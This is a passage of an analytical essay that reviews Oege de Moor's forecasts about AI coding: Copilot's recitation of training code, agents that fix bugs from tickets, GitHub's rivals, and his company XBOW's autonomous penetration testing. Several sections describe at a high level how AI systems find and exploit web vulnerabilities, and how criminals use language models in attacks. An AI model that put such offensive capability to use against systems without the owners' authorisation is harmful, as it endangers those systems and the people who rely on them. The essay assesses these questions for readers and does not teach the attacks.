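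Ziegler measured copying directly in a study published by GitHub (2021). Nearly 300 employees had used Copilot in their daily work during the internal trial. He took all 453,780 Python suggestions they had received up to 7 May 2021 and searched them for long runs of text that also appeared in the training code. He counted every name, bracket and punctuation mark as a "word" and ignored spacing. A run had to be at least 60 of these words long, or about six lines of ordinary code, and could include what the programmer had already typed.

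The search left 473 suggestions. Ziegler removed near-duplicates, which left 185. He then set aside 144 that he did not consider quotations: repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. He called the remaining 41 "recitations". They came to about one for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot with Python, or one in 11,000 suggestions.

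The sorting was partly a matter of judgement, and Ziegler worked for the company selling the product. He published the matching snippets so that others could sort them differently. Even if all 473 count as copying, they are about 0.1 percent of the suggestions. The length limit is a bigger weakness, because the search could not catch a copied passage of three or four lines, and a few changed variable names could break a longer one into pieces too short to detect. The study therefore gives a good estimate of long, word-for-word copying but little evidence about looser kinds.

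Ziegler also found that the code Copilot recited was already widespread. Each of the 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. One was the text of a common open source licence, which appeared over 700,000 times in the training data. Most recitations came near the start of a file, where the model had little context. GitHub later changed Copilot to wait until a file had some content before making suggestions.

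The courts have not settled how often Copilot copies. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of some copyright claims programmers had brought against GitHub and OpenAI. It held that the programmers had not shown that the systems removed copyright information from existing works, and it did not resolve their claims about open source licences.

Word-for-word copying is a poor explanation of de Moor's result. If the model had memorised an exercise's solution, it should have produced it in the first few attempts, not once in a hundred or a thousand. It is harder to rule out that the model may have partly memorised similar exercises and needed many tries to combine the pieces correctly. The steep drop in Codex's scores on chained operations fits that explanation. A model that adapts familiar solutions can still be very useful, since much everyday code resembles existing code.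 But if that is how the model solved them, de Moor's exercises would be a better guide to how models would do on routine work than on problems unlike anything in their training.

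## Which of de Moor's expectations have held up?

De Moor made one forecast in his 2020 memo and most of the others in the Sequoia Capital interview of 10 December 2024. Several have come true, and in one case AI did much better than he expected. The forecast that has held up worst is that rivals would find it very hard to take professional programmers away from GitHub.

### Fixing bugs from a ticket

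In the memo, de Moor speculated that AI might one day fix a bug using only the issue ticket, the written report of what is wrong. By December 2024 he thought this ability was "emerging". GitHub now sells it. *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, a guide by rkalani1 based on GitHub's documentation, describes the steps. A programmer assigns a ticket to Copilot, which copies the project to a remote machine, reads the code, makes a plan, changes the code and opens a draft pull request. The programmer then reviews the changes, asks for corrections and merges the result.

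Copilot's agent had opened 1.9 million pull requests by June 2026, according to Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot*, a page that tracks the agent's public work. That total includes pull requests that programmers rejected. It is also a poor guide to current use, since Amplifying found none of the agent's pull requests among 1,999 recent public ones in September. Of the agent's merged pull requests that Amplifying sampled, only 32 percent touched a test file. The rest may have relied on tests that the project already had, but some probably had no automatic check that the bug was gone.

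Models can now do far more than fix a typical bug. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of OpenAI's earlier o3 at about two. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A later METR report finds that models' abilities in AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

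De Moor was right that a ticket would be enough to start from, though a person usually still decides whether to accept the fix. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of open source projects rejected half of the AI fixes they reviewed, even though the fixes had passed the tests in a standard set of real bug reports. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. *AI Engineer Singapore · Day 1* (2026), a conference summary, reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce 3,000 pull requests a week, 65 percent of which are merged after a single attempt.

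### Design for people, details for AI

De Moor told Sequoia Capital that professional programming would become "much more about the conceptual ideas". He expected programmers to sketch the main parts of a system and how they fit together, and AI to fill in the details.

Many experienced programmers now describe their work in much this way. Willison (2025) quotes one of them, Obie Fernandez, who says that agents take over "the mechanical expression" of code and leave the programmer with "judgment, tradeoffs, and intent". For *The new identity of a developer* (2025), GitHub interviewed programmers about delegating work to AI, but it deliberately chose advanced users. Their habits may spread but are not evidence of what the average programmer does.

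People still disagree about how much work they can safely hand over to agents. At a 2026 debate on letting agents run in a loop, even the critics accepted unattended work if it was mechanical and had a clear specification and tests, according to AI Engineer (2026). They objected to letting the agent decide whether it had built the right thing. Tests can't settle that if the person who wrote them misunderstood what the users needed.

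De Moor kept to his view in a later talk with a partner at Altimeter Capital, an investor in XBOW. He said architectural design remained a fundamentally human task, according to XBOW's summary, *Hackers with GPUs Offensive Security in the AI Era*, which sometimes calls him "Ulfar". The forecast has held so far but may not for long. METR's time horizons show that models are completing longer and longer tasks. They do not measure design directly, but longer tasks usually involve more design decisions.

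### Will programmers keep the conversation instead of the code?

De Moor's boldest forecast was that programmers may stop treating code as the thing they make. "The artifact that you make as a developer is the conversation with the model," he told Sequoia Capital, and he thought developers should store that conversation because it records what the program is supposed to do. He compared this change to the earlier move from machine language to higher-level programming languages. English, perhaps with some diagrams, would be the next level up.

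His old group had already tried something similar. According to GitHub Next's *Projects* page, SpecLang dates from November 2023 and explored whether people could develop software entirely in natural language and leave the implementation to AI tools. The page now lists SpecLang as archived. That alone means little, because the original Copilot is listed as archived too, but SpecLang is also the project that appears between gravestones on Aftandilian's slide.

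The comparison with programming languages has a weak point. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, follows the definition of the language, so a programmer can throw away its output and produce an equivalent program later. A language model has much more freedom. Suppose a shop owner asks for a 10 percent discount for regular customers, and the model also rounds prices down to the nearest penny without being asked, and perhaps without the conversation mentioning it. If the owner gives the same conversation to a newer model next year, the prices may change. A conversation with a model doesn't guarantee that the program matches its specification, as the program derivation de Moor had worked on at Oxford did.

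Some teams have nevertheless moved part of the way. StrongDM, a software company, uses written specifications and test scenarios to direct agents that write code without human review, according to a 2026 AI Engineer page. This method is closer to SpecLang than to de Moor's stored conversation, because a specification states what the program should do, while a conversation also contains false starts and instructions that the programmer later reversed.

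GitHub still shows people the code, even in Spark, its tool for people with little programming experience. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, discussed why in Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents*, a June 2026 interview. He also described how GitHub staff now share "skills", files of English instructions for AI that anyone can open and edit. People at GitHub now store and revise English, but they do so alongside code. De Moor gave this forecast no date beyond "longer term", so it could still come true.

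### More people making software

De Moor said the biggest change would be "many, many more people" creating their own software. This has clearly happened, although he was partly describing a trend already under way. GitHub reported over 50 million developers in 2020, and Latent Space gives more than 200 million for 2026. Those figures include people who learned to program in the ordinary way, and Daigle's interview discusses what counts as a "developer" now.

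Newton, a consulting firm of 700 people, gives a clearer picture. Most of its staff are operations specialists whose main tools were Excel and Power BI. In late 2025 it set out to teach all of them "vibe coding", or making software by describing it to AI. By the time IT Revolution published *Making Vibe Coding a Core Skill* (2026), about 40 percent were actively doing so. In one case, six hours of work in pairs replaced a job that a contractor had quoted at a month. The firm chose that example itself, but its staff are the kind of people de Moor expected to make software.

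### GitHub's rivals

The Sequoia Capital hosts asked de Moor whether a startup could beat GitHub in AI coding tools. He said he admired the startups Cursor and Factory, but "it's really difficult to compete with the distribution of a juggernaut like ...". He saw more room for startups in serving people who do not code for a living, and said Replit served them well. Replit's founder and its vice president of AI had invested in XBOW, according to de Moor's funding announcement.

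De Moor had good reason to back GitHub, which already had the programmers, their code and their employers' contracts. According to Every, 15 million developers were still using Copilot in May 2025. But by that year, excitement had moved to newer tools such as Cursor and Windsurf, according to The Verge's *GitHub's CEO says AI coding is 'here to stay'*. OpenAI, whose models had powered the first Copilot, then became a large competitor. Monthly use of its coding agent, Codex, grew more than tenfold between January and July 2026, according to moon.fm's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026). In July, Codex and the related ChatGPT Work reached a combined 10 million users.

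These figures don't show that GitHub has lost. The 10 million include office workers who may never look at code, and Copilot's figure of 15 million is from a year earlier. OpenAI also isn't the kind of small startup the hosts were asking about. It could offer Codex to people who already used ChatGPT, so its growth partly supports de Moor's belief in distribution. But he was wrong to treat distribution as mainly GitHub's advantage, because a company that made the models could also have a huge audience.

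### Old flaws in new code

De Moor also expected AI to spread security flaws. He said that the models had learned from public source code and that older public code contains many vulnerabilities, so "we generate much more code with more security problems". His explanation is plausible, because a model that predicts what programmers usually write may well reproduce their usual mistakes, such as SQL injection.

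De Moor gave no measurement to support this claim, and his company sells a remedy, which are reasons for some caution. His point about quantity is easier to defend. Latent Space reports that the number of commits, or recorded changes to code, on GitHub has grown about 14-fold. Even if each new commit had half as many flaws as before, there would be seven times as many new flaws. Many of those commits are probably in small personal projects that nobody attacks, but the rate of flaws would have to fall a long way to offset that much growth.

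The other part, that models repeat the particular flaws in old code, is harder to establish. The code-review company Greptile found that different models leave characteristic bugs, according to *AI Engineer Singapore · Day 1*, but a bug is not necessarily a security flaw, and a model's characteristic bugs may not come from old code. Public records of vulnerabilities do not establish it either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Much of that rise probably came from better searching, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was finding bugs that people had written long before Copilot and that had survived for years in heavily tested software.

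### From Copilot to XBOW

XBOW grew out of a gap in de Moor's earlier security work. Semmle's product flagged possible vulnerabilities, but researchers had to prove by hand that an attacker could use them. He told Sequoia Capital that he found this "kind of embarrassing". While working on Copilot, he hoped that language models would do security analysis, though he admitted that simulated attacks were not on his list in the summer of 2020.

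Such a simulated attack is called a penetration test. A company hires experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, typically for about $18,000 and only once or twice a year. De Moor wanted to automate the work so that companies could test after every change. Several Copilot colleagues joined him, including Albert Ziegler, Andrew Rice and Aqeel Siddiqui, whom XBOW's *Leadership* page lists as heads of AI, engineering and product. The Oxford exercises had taught de Moor that a model may succeed if it gets enough attempts, so XBOW planned to sell customers extra "attack hours" for a more thorough search.

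The lesson still applies to much stronger models. XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 on XBOW's web tests. But it was expensive, and for some jobs several tries with a cheaper model were better value than one with Mythos.

De Moor underestimated how soon XBOW would work well. He recalled thinking at the start of 2024 that it would take at least a year to become reasonably proficient, and would even then match only "a mediocre human pen tester". De Moor (2024) reported in *Introducing XBOW* that by July it had solved 75 percent of 543 public training exercises. It scored 85 percent on 104 new challenges, made to rule out memorised answers.

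XBOW then hired five professionals to attempt the same 104 challenges, which it had commissioned from penetration-testing firms. The professionals had 40 hours, while XBOW's system took 28 minutes. The most experienced of them matched the system's score of 85 percent, and the next best scored 59. Together the five solved 87.5 percent, about three challenges more than the system. The top professional still did better than the system on the hardest problems.

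XBOW ran this test on its own product, and each challenge had a definite answer to find, which real systems don't. XBOW also reported elapsed time but not cost, and a program can work on many challenges at once. The comparison is hard to repeat, because XBOW published the challenges in November 2024 and newer models may have trained on them. When 0sec (2026) tried the original set, 39 of the 104 no longer built. Even so, about seven months after the company's founding, its product tied with a specialist who had more than 20 years' experience, which is far better than the mediocre result de Moor had expected.

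He was less cautious by December 2024, when he predicted that XBOW would have "significantly transformed the state of web security" by the following summer. He hoped to show this on open source software and on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In August 2025, Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the system had reached first place on HackerOne's global ranking. Futurism doubted the company's description of it as "fully autonomous". Ziegler later wrote in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that people checked the reports for compliance before submission but did not help find the flaws. XBOW got the demonstration de Moor wanted, but one product's ranking does not show that web security was transformed.

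De Moor also expected AI to go beyond human methods of attack "in a couple of months and certainly within years". The shorter estimate looks wrong. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability from it.

### Should defenders build it first?

De Moor told Sequoia Capital that his company had to create XBOW, because otherwise "the bad guys will get there first". This assumes that the technology is coming whatever XBOW does, and that defenders who have it early can fix their systems before attackers find the weaknesses. He acknowledged in 2024 that malicious hackers could use AI in the same way.

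The first assumption now has good support. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) lists several cases from the summer of 2025 in which criminals or Russian malware used language models in attacks. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* argues that cheap, downloadable models can find the same classes of bugs as Mythos. If so, XBOW could not have prevented attackers from getting this ability by declining to build it.

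XBOW limits access to its own system. The system runs only in the cloud, so the company can see what customers are testing, and customers must prove that they own the target. Software checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks any it cannot confirm is safe. These limits may prevent misuse of XBOW, but they don't stop attackers from building a similar system.

The second assumption is weaker, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, points out that, by Anthropic's account, developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Some delay is normal soon after a discovery. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems go unpatched for months or years, and that open source maintainers often lack the resources to keep up. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so faster discovery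 on both sides could favour attackers.

De Moor's argument works best for a company that tests its own software before release, since it can delay the release until the flaws are fixed. It is much weaker for software already running on millions of machines whose owners are slow to update. He seems to accept some of this. According to XBOW's summary of another conversation with Altimeter, he expects more disruption in the near term and thinks defenders will gain the advantage later. XBOW also plans to build agents that repair the flaws they find.
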